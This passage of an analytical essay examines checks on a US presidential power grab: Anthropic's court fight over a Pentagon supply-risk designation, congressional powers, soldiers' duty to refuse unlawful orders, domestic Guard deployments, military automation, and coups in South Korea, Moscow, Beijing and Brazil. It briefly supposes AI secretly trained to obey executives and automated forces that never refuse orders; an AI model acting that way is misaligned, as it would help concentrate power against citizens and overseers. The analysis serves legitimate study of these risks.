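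Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged his use of each in a different court. According to its brief (Anthropic, 2026), one designation used 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a law on military procurement, and the other used 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 law on the security of federal supply chains.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the first designation on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The military procurement law defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin found that Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down a model once the department has it. She also thought the government had not acted as if it feared sabotage. Hegseth had just proposed to treat the company as essential to national security, and a day after the designation a senior official emailed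 Amodei that the two sides were "very close". She concluded that the government had exceeded the statute, denied Anthropic a fair process and illegally retaliated against it for its public criticism. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that she also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled the other way on the second designation. In April it refused to suspend the measure, contrasting the risk to the military with a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Constitution protected Anthropic's advocacy but that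 the advocacy had not caused the exclusion, according to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). The department had tolerated the advocacy throughout 2024 and 2025, had included Anthropic in a $200 million contract, and acted only when the company rejected a term that the department considered essential. Katsas also accepted Hegseth's concern that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause a military operation to fail, according to Reuters. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the statute did not authorise the measure. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

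The two rulings conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different statutes and both courts accept that the department may choose its own suppliers. Katsas is probably right that the refusal set off the dispute. But a failed negotiation doesn't explain why Hegseth also tried to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. For these broader measures, Lin's view that the government wanted to make an example of the company is more convincing. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer made a similar point at the appeal hearing, saying that the government could simply not buy the model if it didn't suit its needs.

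The administration's defenders make the accountability argument here too. Hegseth said that the commander-in-chief and the American people should decide the fate of the armed forces, not "unelected tech executives". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that national security can't end judicial review, but he argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. This argument has some force, since several of Forethought's coup scenarios begin with executives who control the military's AI. Anthropic's terms gave it much less power than those executives have, because it could neither watch nor stop what the department did.

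On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still open in November. Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Axios reported that the government was expected to appeal against Lin's decision (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). Under the rulings so far, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems, but the president can't ban it from the whole government.

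For estimating the risk of a power grab, it matters more that the refusal deprived the government of very little. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon almost immediately. A company's refusal achieves little while a capable competitor is willing to sign, whereas one person's refusal can stop an illegal order if the leader has nobody else to carry it out. The D.C. Circuit's concern about overly constrained models could also count against a developer that trained its AI to refuse unlawful orders, although this case did not involve such a model.

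### Congress from January 2027

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. A simple majority lets them hold hearings, issue subpoenas and refuse to fund an AI programme. Refusing funding is the easiest to sustain, because funding lapses unless Congress renews it. Subpoenas are harder to enforce. If an official ignores one, Congress can ask the Justice Department to prosecute, but the president controls that department. Congress can also sue, but this may take years. Overriding a veto or removing the president would require many Republican votes.

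A new AI law would therefore usually need Trump's signature. The news site Transformer, in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), describes three major federal proposals on frontier AI (the most capable models): Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. None had become law by early December. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

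Each proposal would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, whose head the president can dismiss. The regulator might detect a company that was secretly training AI to obey its own executives, which no agency now has a clear duty to look for. But it would be a poor check on the president, and requiring companies to get its approval could even add to his power over them. For example, an administration that wanted a developer to drop its limits on military use could threaten to delay the developer's next model.

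## Whether the US military would refuse unlawful domestic orders

American soldiers must refuse an order to commit an obvious crime. They must obey almost every other order, and they can go to prison for misjudging which kind they have received. Whether they would stop a president from using the armed forces against his opponents therefore depends largely on how obviously illegal his orders are. The orders in the domestic deployments of 2025 and 2026 were seldom obviously illegal, and the troops generally obeyed them.

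### The duty to obey and the duty to refuse

Everyone who joins the US armed forces swears to support and defend the Constitution. Enlisted members also promise to obey the president and their officers, in accordance with military law. Officers don't make this promise, but the Uniform Code of Military Justice requires both groups to obey lawful orders. Anyone who wilfully disobeys a superior officer's lawful command faces up to five years in prison, or death in wartime.

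The obligation to refuse unlawful orders comes from the same code, as the watchdog group POGO explains in *Fact Sheet Refusing Unlawful Orders*. The obligation is narrow because courts-martial presume that an order is lawful, and a subordinate who disobeys does so at his own risk. The only exception to this presumption is a "patently illegal" order, such as one to commit a crime. In 1971 a court-martial convicted Lieutenant William Calley of murdering at least 22 civilians at My Lai in Vietnam, rejecting his defence that he had followed orders. The case was less clear when Specialist Michael New refused to wear United Nations insignia for a peacekeeping mission in 1995. He believed the order was illegal, but the military judge ruled that it was lawful, and New lost his career.

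A soldier who cared only about avoiding punishment would refuse an order if

u × m × O > (1 − u) × R,

where u is the probability that the order is unlawful, m is the chance that someone later punishes him for obeying an unlawful order, O is the penalty for that, and R is the penalty for refusing a lawful one. If the two penalties are equal and m is 10%, he should refuse only if he is at least 91% sure that the order is unlawful. If the prospect of a pardon cuts m to 2%, he needs to be 98% sure. Many soldiers would refuse for reasons of conscience well before that point, but the law gives them little encouragement. The president, meanwhile, is probably immune from prosecution for giving the order.

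### Lawful orders that could still damage democracy

The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use federal troops to "execute the laws" unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. In practice it keeps soldiers out of ordinary police work such as arrests, patrols and crowd control. It doesn't apply to National Guard units under a governor's command. The Washington, D.C., Guard answers to the president instead of a governor, but the Justice Department has long held that it too can operate outside the Act.

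The main exception is the Insurrection Act. Just Security's *Trump v. Illinois* describes its three provisions. The first lets the president send troops when a state asks for help against an insurrection. The second lets him send them whenever he "considers" that unlawful obstructions or a rebellion make it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts. The third covers domestic violence or conspiracies that deprive people of their rights or obstruct federal law. Neither of the last two requires the state's consent. The Act's broad wording has also served democratic ends. In 1957, President Dwight Eisenhower used it to protect black students in Little Rock, Arkansas, whom the governor had tried to keep out of school.

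The same wording would help a president with worse intentions. Suppose he sent troops to several cities that favor the opposition shortly before an election, citing violence at protests. Federal law bars soldiers from polling places, but they could stand a few streets away and frighten voters into staying home. Each soldier would have an order to keep the peace, backed by a signed proclamation and a valid statute. A private at a roadblock can't tell whether the president has exaggerated the violence across the city, and military law doesn't require him to investigate.

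### What soldiers say they would do

The best-known recent evidence on soldiers' attitudes is a survey of 818 active-duty service members by the Human Security Lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. OpenVoiceNews' *U.S. Troops Navigate Duty Amid Illegal Orders* (2025) dates the survey to 13–30 June 2025, when troops were on the streets of Los Angeles. According to UMass Amherst (2025), 80% understood their duty to uphold the Constitution, human rights and humanitarian law even if ordered to violate them. The College Fix reports that 9% would "obey any order", 9% didn't know and 2% had no comment. The 80% therefore seems to include everyone who could imagine disobeying some order, which is an easy standard to meet.

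The researchers also asked the troops to describe such orders in their own words. According to Kiowa County Press' *Just follow orders or obey the law?*, just over 40% gave specific examples. The most common was harming civilians, which 26% of respondents named, and another 15% named violations such as torturing prisoners or harming American troops. These are mostly battlefield crimes, whereas an executive coup would more likely begin with orders to guard a parliament building, close a road or escort officials collecting ballot boxes.

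Charli Carpenter and Geraldine Santoso, who ran the survey, are cautious about what it can predict. In Talking Points Memo's *Majority of US Troops Surveyed Say They’re Aware of Their Duty*, they note that troops learn to obey and have no training in legal nuances. In UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders*, Carpenter calls whether they would actually disobey "a murkier question". People are poor judges of their own obedience. When the psychologist Stanley Milgram described his experiment to 110 people, all expected to defy an experimenter who told them to give a stranger increasingly severe electric shocks. In the actual experiment, 26 of 40 volunteers continued to the highest setting (the shocks were fake).

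Attitudes can also shift quickly in a crisis. UMass Amherst's *As Iran Crisis Unfolded, Military-Trained Americans’ Support of President’s Sole Authority* reports the same lab's finding that military-trained Americans' support for the president's sole authority over nuclear weapons fell by 10 percentage points during a bombing campaign against Iran. After a terrorist attack, their support for presidential power might rise instead.

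A soldier has to recognise an order as unlawful before the duty to refuse comes into play:

P(refuses) = P(recognises the order as unlawful) × P(refuses | recognises it).

The survey mostly measures willingness to refuse, but refusal also depends on whether soldiers recognise an order as unlawful. Suppose 80% of soldiers would refuse an order they recognised as unlawful. If 90% recognise that an order to shoot peaceful protesters is unlawful, each soldier refuses with probability 0.72, and an order that needs ten soldiers to comply, each deciding independently, has almost no chance of being carried out. If only 10% regard a disputed deployment as unlawful, each refuses with probability 0.08, and all ten comply 43% of the time.

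### Los Angeles

On 7 June 2025, after protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles, President Trump took part of California's National Guard into federal service against the governor's wishes. JURIST's *Federal judge orders Trump to end California National Guard federalization* (2025) notes that Trump was the first president to use the relevant law over a governor's objection. He eventually sent about 4,000 Guard members and 700 Marines. He did not invoke the Insurrection Act, so the Posse Comitatus Act still applied.

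The trial that followed produced unusually detailed evidence of how a military handles a doubtful order. In *Newsom v. Trump* (2025), Judge Charles Breyer of the US District Court for the Northern District of California described a briefing on the first day at which a civilian official who had taught courses on the Posse Comitatus Act told senior Army officers that federalised troops could not enforce the law. Everyone in the room agreed. The task force's commander, Major General Scott Sherman, testified that his second priority, after his troops' welfare and safety, was making them follow the rules on force. Every soldier and Marine on the mission received legal training, with slides that listed twelve forbidden activities.

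The instructions then changed, and the troops were told, at first only orally, that four of the twelve activities (security patrols, traffic control, crowd control and riot control) fell under a "constitutional exception" for protecting federal property, staff and functions. That advice came "all the way from the top" of the Defense Department. An Army representative coached federal agencies to ask for "protection" instead of "security" when requesting troops. The troops were also told to report any violation of the rules on force, including the Posse Comitatus Act, but none is known to have done so.

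Breyer ruled on 2 September 2025 that the deployment had violated the Act. The officers knew the law and took it seriously, but this didn't prevent what the judge found to be a systematic violation, because their superiors had told them that the law permitted it. Sherman testified that when he objected to a planned operation in a city park, a senior Border Patrol official questioned his loyalty to the country. The operation still took place later.

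The troops mostly stood guard, so the case does not show that they would have fired on the crowd. Soldiers may also reasonably trust their department's lawyers on a question that divides judges, and the ruling was on hold pending an appeal in December 2025, according to the California Governor's Office (2025). The case is strong evidence only about orders that are mild, legally arguable and approved by the department's own lawyers, though a careful president could give many such orders.

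### What the courts did

Judges first had to decide whether they could question the president's reasons. Trump used 10 U.S.C. § 12406, which lets a president federalise the Guard if there is an invasion, a rebellion or the danger of either, or if he is "unable with the regular forces" to execute federal law. Breyer ruled within days that Trump had met none of these conditions. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put that ruling on hold. It accepted that judges could review Trump's decision but asked only whether his assessment fell within "a range of honest judgment", according to the summary of the court's *State of Oregon v. Trump* (2025).

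The Supreme Court took a different approach in *Trump v. Illinois*, refusing by six votes to three on 23 December 2025 to lift a district judge's block on deploying the National Guard around Chicago. Trump had federalised 300 members of the Illinois Guard on 4 October and brought in others from Texas, and the judge had quickly blocked their deployment. The majority decided that "regular forces" probably means the professional military, so a president may call up the Guard under this provision only if the military could lawfully enforce the law but is unable to do so. The Posse Comitatus Act usually forbids the military to enforce the law. The administration argued that troops who protected federal buildings and staff weren't enforcing the law. The majority answered that, if so, the administration could not rely on a statute that exists to help the president enforce the law.

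Trump then announced that he was withdrawing the federalised Guard from Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland, but promised to return, perhaps in a "much different and stronger form". On 23 October 2026 the Ninth Circuit also rejected the Los Angeles deployment, with a split panel upholding Breyer's original injunction (Law360, *9th Circ. Blocks Trump's Calif. National Guard Deployment*). According to a press release from the governor's office, the court found that Trump's claim of a rebellion was not even a "colorable", or plausible, assessment (*Ninth Circuit Rules Trump's Federalization of California National Guard Was Illegal*, 2026). The law professor Ilya Somin welcomed the court's narrow definition of rebellion and its limited deference to the president, but noted that the decision had little immediate effect because the troops had left months earlier (*Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally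 Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*, 2026).

The litigation shows that courts can restrain a president who obeys them, but how quickly they do so varies widely. A judge in Illinois stopped the deployment within a week, while in California the Ninth Circuit ruled against Trump's order more than sixteen months after he gave it, which is far too long to stop a power grab.

The Supreme Court also left alternatives open, since it did not rule on the Insurrection Act. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who agreed with the result on narrower grounds, warned that the decision could lead presidents to send regular soldiers instead of the Guard. According to Just Security, this would be awkward for the administration, which had told the Court that regular troops were less suited to keeping the peace in American cities and had cited a retired general's remark about their "aggressive mindset". The administration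 had also praised Guard members' local knowledge and community ties. Those ties, which a robot would lack, are one reason to expect Guard members to refuse to hurt their neighbours.

### Washington's long deployment

Troops have been on the streets of Washington, D.C., since August 2025. Just under 3,000 remained in September 2026, after 11 states had withdrawn theirs (Brown, *Nearly 3,000 Guard Troops Remain in D.C. as Louisiana Sends More*, 2026). Democratic governors had sent some of their Guard members in June 2026, ahead of the country's 250th anniversary (Lonsdorf, *In a first since Trump deployed the guard to D.C*, 2026). The governors' choices show that states still have some control over who serves in Washington, although other states have been willing to send replacements. A smaller deployment to New Orleans ended in August 2026 after eight months (Slayton, *National Guard ends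 eight-month deployment to New Orleans*, 2026).

The Washington mission has grown step by step. On 29 October 2026 Hegseth authorised up to 60 marked patrol cars, along with Humvees and boats. The troops may detain people briefly until police arrive but may not make arrests, gather intelligence or use helicopters, according to Nieberg (2026), in *Hegseth adds more Humvees, patrol cards and boats to DC Guard mission*. None of these steps looks like an order that a soldier would have to refuse.

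The end date of the National Guard deployment in Washington matters more than the troops' equipment. The administration has extended the deployment through January 2029, according to WTOP News' *Washington grapples with a National Guard deployment extended until 2029* (2026), so it covers the 2028 presidential election and Congress's count of the electoral votes the following January. A president who wanted to interfere with the count would already have troops nearby and wouldn't need a suspicious new order to bring them in. The same troops could also protect Congress from a mob, as Guard members belatedly did on 6 January 2021.

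### Who tells soldiers what is legal

Soldiers rely on others to judge whether orders are lawful, so a president can affect their behaviour by replacing the people who advise them. In February 2025 Trump dismissed General Charles Q. Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the country's highest-ranking officer. Hegseth also removed the head of the Navy and the Air Force's second-ranking general, and said he would replace the top uniformed lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force. He said he wanted lawyers who gave sound constitutional advice and did not act as roadblocks.

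Presidents have the right to choose their generals, and many have dismissed one. Harry Truman removed Douglas MacArthur in 1951 for publicly challenging his policy in Korea, and historians generally regard that as a victory for civilian control. Replacing the senior lawyers is more worrying for whether troops would refuse unlawful orders, because in Los Angeles the troops' view of what was legal changed as soon as the department's did. New lawyers might be just as independent, but knowing why their predecessors lost their jobs could make them less willing to object.

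In November 2025 six Democratic members of Congress who had served in the military or intelligence agencies released a video telling troops, "You can refuse illegal orders". One of them, Senator Elissa Slotkin, said serving troops had told her they feared being held liable for operations such as the attacks on suspected drug boats in the Caribbean (Katie Couric Media's *Just Follow Orders or Obey the Law?*). Trump called the video seditious and said such behaviour was punishable by death. Hegseth argued that it undermined discipline, and he moved to reduce the military rank and pension of Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain. In February 2026 a grand jury declined to indict the lawmakers, and a federal judge temporarily blocked Kelly's punishment.

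The lawmakers stated the law correctly but named no particular order, so a soldier who agreed with them would still not have known what to refuse. The attempt to punish Kelly may have influenced the troops more. Retired officers are among the few people with military authority who can criticise an order without disobeying one, and the attempt gives other retired officers a reason to keep quiet.

### A professional ethic or an ethic of obedience

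Scholars of civil-military relations disagree about what American officers would do in a hard case. Many officers learned their professional ideal from Samuel Huntington's *The Soldier and the State* (1957), which holds that civilians control an army best by treating it as a profession with its own expertise and keeping it out of politics.

Those who trust this ethic can point to statements by defense leaders in 2020 and 2021. Defense Secretary Mark Esper publicly opposed using the Insurrection Act against protesters in June 2020. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Congress that summer that the military would have no role in settling a disputed election. After the attack on the Capitol, the Joint Chiefs reminded all troops that Joe Biden would become president on 20 January. None of them had to disobey an order, because they spoke up early enough to discourage anyone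 from giving one.

Milley also said that Congress and the courts should settle such a dispute. His answer fits a second reading, in which the officers' ethic consists mainly of obedience to lawful authority. Peter Feaver argues in *Armed Servants* (2003) that civilians have a "right to be wrong", and that officers who disagree should advise and then comply. Richard Kohn goes further in *The Erosion of Civilian Control of the Military in the United States Today* (2002), writing that officers should carry out lawful orders even if they consider them immoral. Both defend obedience only to lawful orders, because they worry that an army that chooses among those orders itself becomes a danger to democracy. The history of coups supports this concern.

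In *Paradoxes of Professionalism* (2020), Risa Brooks argues that Huntington's ideal itself has a weakness, because officers who think of themselves as apolitical may not notice the political effects of their actions. For example, an officer who sends troops to a protest because the paperwork is correct may sincerely believe he has stayed out of politics.

Both readings predict that most American soldiers would refuse to massacre protesters and would accept a properly signed deployment order. They differ on the cases in between, where the evidence from Los Angeles favours the second. But an ethic of obedience to lawful authority could still stop a coup if a court acted in time. A clear Supreme Court ruling would turn a debatable order into an obviously illegal one, and every officer would know that the others had heard about it too. Weingast argues that citizens need this kind of shared knowledge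 before they can resist together, and Singh argues the same about officers. Trump withdrew the Guard after the Illinois ruling, so no officer has yet had to choose between the president and the Court.

### What automation would change

If the troops in Los Angeles had been robots that followed the Defense Department's reading of the law, they would have behaved much as the soldiers did. Automation would therefore remove little protection in disputed cases, where human soldiers are already a weak check. It would remove the most in cases where soldiers are a strong check, such as when they are ordered to shoot at a peaceful crowd, because a machine would refuse that order only if its designers had built it to.

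The Defense Department's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. The January 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each shot. Weapons that select and attack targets on their own generally need approval from senior officials before development and again before use, though the deputy defense secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Congress has required the department to report changes to the directive, but not to get permission for them. The directive was written for foreign wars. It requires compliance with the law of war but doesn't specify whose orders a weapon should follow if a president and a court disagree.

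Hegseth announced in September 2026 that he would combine the services' scattered drone programmes in an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, 2026). It is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027 under a four-star officer, and the Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). Each service will add its own component command (Myers and Tucker, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). The Army is also setting up a separate Futures and Autonomous Systems Command (Scanlon, *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*, 2026).

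The new command is meant to get large numbers of cheap drones into service quickly. That is an ordinary military purpose and not evidence of a plan to use them at home. The command will still employ many people, and one of its first tasks is to create careers for robotics specialists. But it would place more of the country's uncrewed weapons under one officer whom the president chooses, whereas today a plotter would need cooperation from several services. Congress has some influence because a new combatant command requires legislation, and the incoming majority could attach conditions on domestic use. That influence is limited by a provision in the memo, quoted by Vincent, that without new legislation the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

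Drones can't yet do most of what a domestic power grab requires. The table gives a rough division of the work as of late 2026.

| Task | What machines can do | Who could still refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Watching streets and tracking opponents | Most of it | The few people who run the system |
| Holding a building or roadblock | Watch and threaten, but not search or question people | Soldiers on the spot |
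| Arresting officials or lawmakers | Very little | Arrest teams and jailers |
| Firing on a crowd | The attack itself | The operator and the commander, if the system needs them |
| Keeping the force running | Some planning and supply | Mechanics, armourers and communications staff |

Robots that could take over the second and third tasks would make the biggest difference. Forethought cites an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to operate and that mass production could bring this below $1, but adds that these robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at every task. The legal limits on using them would also depend on who owned them. The Posse Comitatus Act covers the armed forces, so it would not stop the Department of Homeland Security from using its own robots for police work.

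### How many units would have to be automated

The force could be small. About 4,700 troops went to Los Angeles, and just under 3,000 were in Washington in September 2026. Each deployment was less than 0.4% of the roughly 1.3 million people on active duty. Whether such a force could hold the capital would depend on how many other units intervened.

Suppose a president tries to seize power illegally while 20 military units are close enough to intervene, and the president's obedient force can hold off three of them but not four. Each human unit decides independently whether to intervene, and automated units never do. The table shows the president's chance of success if the probability that each human unit intervenes is 0.2 in a military with weak norms and 0.5 in one with strong norms. Both probabilities are invented.

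| Human units left, out of 20 | Weak norms (each intervenes with probability 0.2) | Strong norms (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 88% | 17% |
| 5 | 99% | 81% |

Strong norms still help a great deal when half of the units are automated, but they lose most of their effect by the time three-quarters are. The military's professional ethic should therefore predict resilience fairly well early in automation and poorly later on. The calculation probably understates the danger, because it ignores the fighting power that automated units would add to the president's side. It also treats the units' decisions as independent. If commanders wait to see what others do, as Singh's theory implies, one early intervention could bring in all the rest, or a visible robot force could deter all of them from leaving their barracks.

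The share of forces that is automated also matters most near the capital. Thousands of autonomous drones on Pacific islands would do little to help a president seize Washington, but automating the few units stationed around the city could remove most of the soldiers in a position to stop him.

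## Case studies of leaders who needed soldiers and officials to break the constitution

The number of units that intervene in a crisis depends on what commanders decide within a few hours, usually without knowing what others have decided. South Korea has the fullest record of such decisions, because parliament, the Constitutional Court and several criminal courts have since questioned the people who made them.

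### South Korea's night of martial law

President Yoon declared martial law at 10:23 p.m. on 3 December 2024, according to Reuters' *South Korea's short-lived martial law*. Parliament can end martial law by a majority vote of its 300 members, so he had to keep the vote below 151. GIGA Focus Asia traces his plans to March 2024 and reports that he had given key posts in the army, police and intelligence service to men from his old high school. About 1,500 soldiers took part, by the defence ministry's count (The Korea Times, *Some 1,500 troops mobilized for Dec. 3 martial law operations*, 2024), with 100 vehicles and 12 helicopters (Lim, *1,500 troops, 100 military vehicles, 12 helicopters deployed*).

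The police closed off the parliament compound, and the Constitutional Court found in *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling* that Yoon had phoned the police chief six times. Lawmakers climbed the walls to get in. Opposition leader Lee Jae-myung livestreamed his journey and asked citizens to come and help, as Rising and Kim (2024) describe in *6 hours of anger, bravery and defiance*.

Special forces were supposed to reach parliament by helicopter, but they needed permission from Colonel Kim Moon-sang to cross Seoul's airspace. Won's *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (2025) reports that he refused at 10:46 p.m. and twice more because nobody would clearly tell him the purpose of the flight. The helicopters arrived at 11:40. The Diplomat's *The Martial Law Crisis* (2025) estimates that the refusals delayed them by more than 40 minutes. By around midnight over 150 lawmakers had arrived,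 though many were still struggling to reach the chamber.

Lawmakers and citizens barricaded the entrances, and some soldiers broke windows to get inside. The Constitutional Court found that Yoon had told Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-keun, the special forces commander, to break down the doors and drag everyone out before enough lawmakers had gathered. Lee Jin-woo, who led the Capital Defense Command, told prosecutors that Yoon wanted four soldiers to carry out each lawmaker, according to The Korea Times' *Yoon gave specific orders for martial law arrests, says army commander* (2024). Yoon denied ordering the military to remove anyone, according to JURIST's *Impeached South Korea president denies ordering arrest of lawmakers* (2025).

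The soldiers did not clear the chamber, and nobody fired a shot. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun had orders to bring lawmakers out but told his troops to wait on the far side of a bridge. The commander of an airborne brigade kept the live ammunition himself and told his men to avoid contact with civilians. At 1:02 a.m. parliament voted 190 to 0 to lift martial law, and the troops began leaving within minutes. Yoon's cabinet formally ended martial law at about 4:30.

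### Partial obedience

Most of the people involved obeyed Yoon only in part. Kwak said he received the order to drag out lawmakers and "did not relay it", knowing that anyone who carried it out would later be held legally responsible (OPB's *After trying to impose martial law, South Korea's president faces an impeachment vote* (2024)). But his subordinates testified that he passed it on and even suggested cutting off the electricity (The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sanghyun, Commander of the 1st Airborne Brigade, Testifies*). The police chief, Cho Ji-ho, blockaded parliament but did not help arrest lawmakers.

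Soldiers and officials also partly resisted the operation at the National Election Commission, which Yoon suspected of hiding electoral fraud. The legal director of the Defense Counterintelligence Command and all six of her colleagues objected to searching the commission's servers. The Korea Times (2024) reported that some of the soldiers sent there stalled by eating instant noodles at a nearby shop, and they took no servers. But other troops had already occupied the building, confiscated staff phones and filmed the computer systems.

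This resembles what happened in Los Angeles. Soldiers and police guarded buildings and closed gates, which is ordinary work for them, but balked at dragging elected politicians out of their own chamber. Military lawyers also made a difference in some places. Won reports that the Army's 1st Corps sent no troops after its legal director called the order illegal, while other corps sent some.

Observers disagree about what defeated Yoon. GIGA Focus Asia gives most of the credit to opposition parties and citizens, notes that many units complied, and argues that a less amateurish attempt might have worked. The Diplomat stresses disobedience by lower-ranking soldiers. The Constitutional Court credited both the citizens and the "passive performance of duties by the military and police". The court's account is the most convincing because each explanation depends on the other. Unarmed crowds could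 hold up special forces only if the soldiers were unwilling to hurt them, and the soldiers could not stall indefinitely without openly disobeying. The National Assembly's vote to lift martial law then gave all the soldiers a lawful reason to leave at the same moment, which matters if coups are coordination games, in which each soldier's choice depends on what he expects the others to do.

About 280 soldiers went to parliament in 2024, whereas 98 had been enough to occupy it in May 1980, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Comparing Martial Law and Troop Deployment to the National Assembly in 1980*. The 2024 attempt therefore did not fail for lack of soldiers. In 1980 General Chun Doo-hwan already controlled the army, and few officers expected their colleagues to resist him.

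### Yoon's removal and trials

Parliament impeached Yoon on 14 December, which suspended him from office. He stayed in his residence, where hundreds of presidential guards blocked a first attempt to arrest him. Investigators detained him on 15 January 2025, and on 4 April the Constitutional Court unanimously removed him.

A criminal court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for insurrection on 19 February 2026. It ruled that a president can commit insurrection by using a constitutional power to paralyse parliament. It chose a life sentence over the death penalty partly because the plan was crude and there had been efforts to limit live ammunition and physical force (Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea*). Prosecutors are still seeking the death penalty on appeal, while Yoon's lawyers say he only wanted to alert the public to an obstructive parliament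 (ABC News' *South Korean prosecutor seeks death penalty for ex-President Yoon* (2026)). The Seoul High Court will rule on 26 January 2027 (EconoTimes' *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal* (2026)).

In a separate case, the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence for Yoon in July (ABC News' *S. Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026)). Another court found that Yoon had sent drones over Pyongyang to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law. On 4 December 2026, an appeal court reduced his sentence in that case from 30 years to 23 (Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026)).

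The sentences for his subordinates may matter more for future attempts, because in Dragu and Polborn's model such sentences make the next group of officers more reluctant to obey. The former defence minister received 30 years for insurrection and the police chief 12. In September 2026 a court gave five military commanders between nine and 18 years, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026). Kwak's nine years were the shortest term, so he was punished heavily for helping to deploy the troops even if he did hold back the worst order. Michigan Public (2025) reports that lawmakers have also proposed letting soldiers and officials disobey unlawful orders.

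### Moscow and Beijing

The Soviet coup of August 1991 failed at a similar point. Eight senior officials, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB security service, confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday home in Crimea and sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, elected president of the Russian republic two months earlier, organised resistance from the Russian parliament building, and tens of thousands of people surrounded it.

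The plotters needed elite troops to storm the building, above all the KGB's Alpha group. Its officers inspected the crowd and the barricades and decided not to attack, and army commanders also held back. Alpha's officers had reason to expect that they would be blamed for an attack. In January 1991 Alpha had helped to storm the television tower in Vilnius, where civilians died, and Soviet leaders had denied responsibility. Participants in the August coup later disagreed about who refused first and whether anyone gave a final order to attack. Three protesters died in a clash with armoured vehicles overnight, and on 21 August the defence minister ordered the troops out of the city. The Soviet Union had weak courts and little experience of free elections, so strong institutions can't explain this outcome. It mattered more that a small number of specialised soldiers refused to attack and that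 they could obey an elected rival instead.

In Beijing two years earlier, a general's refusal did not stop the crackdown. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused an order to lead the 38th Group Army against the protesters in and around Tiananmen Square. Crowds stopped the first columns of troops that tried to enter the city. The leadership removed Xu, brought in units from several parts of the country and tried again on the night of 3 June. Soldiers killed hundreds of people, possibly thousands. Xu's army, under other officers, was among the most violent units. A military court sentenced Xu to five years in prison.

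One refusal can stop an order that has to pass through a particular person, but it can't stop a leader who is able to ask somebody else. If each of n units refuses with probability r, independently of the others, the leader finds at least one willing unit with probability

1 − rⁿ.

Even if each unit has an 80% chance of refusing, a leader who can approach ten of them has an 89% chance of finding a willing one. Deng Xiaoping had two weeks to choose among many armies, while Yoon had less than three hours before parliament voted. Institutions that force a quick decision therefore make each refusal more valuable.

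### Commanders in Brazil

Jair Bolsonaro narrowly lost Brazil's presidential election in October 2022. Before leaving office, he discussed a draft decree that would have used emergency powers to overturn the result. He needed the armed forces to enforce it. The heads of the army and the air force told investigators that they had refused to take part. They also said that the head of the navy, Admiral Almir Garnier, had offered his support, which Garnier denied. Bolsonaro never issued the decree.

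On 8 January 2023, a week after Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva became president, Bolsonaro's supporters stormed Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace. Many hoped the army would remove Lula, but it did not. Lula put a civilian in charge of the capital's police instead of giving the army emergency powers. In September 2025 a Supreme Court panel sentenced Bolsonaro to 27 years and three months in prison and Garnier to 24 years.

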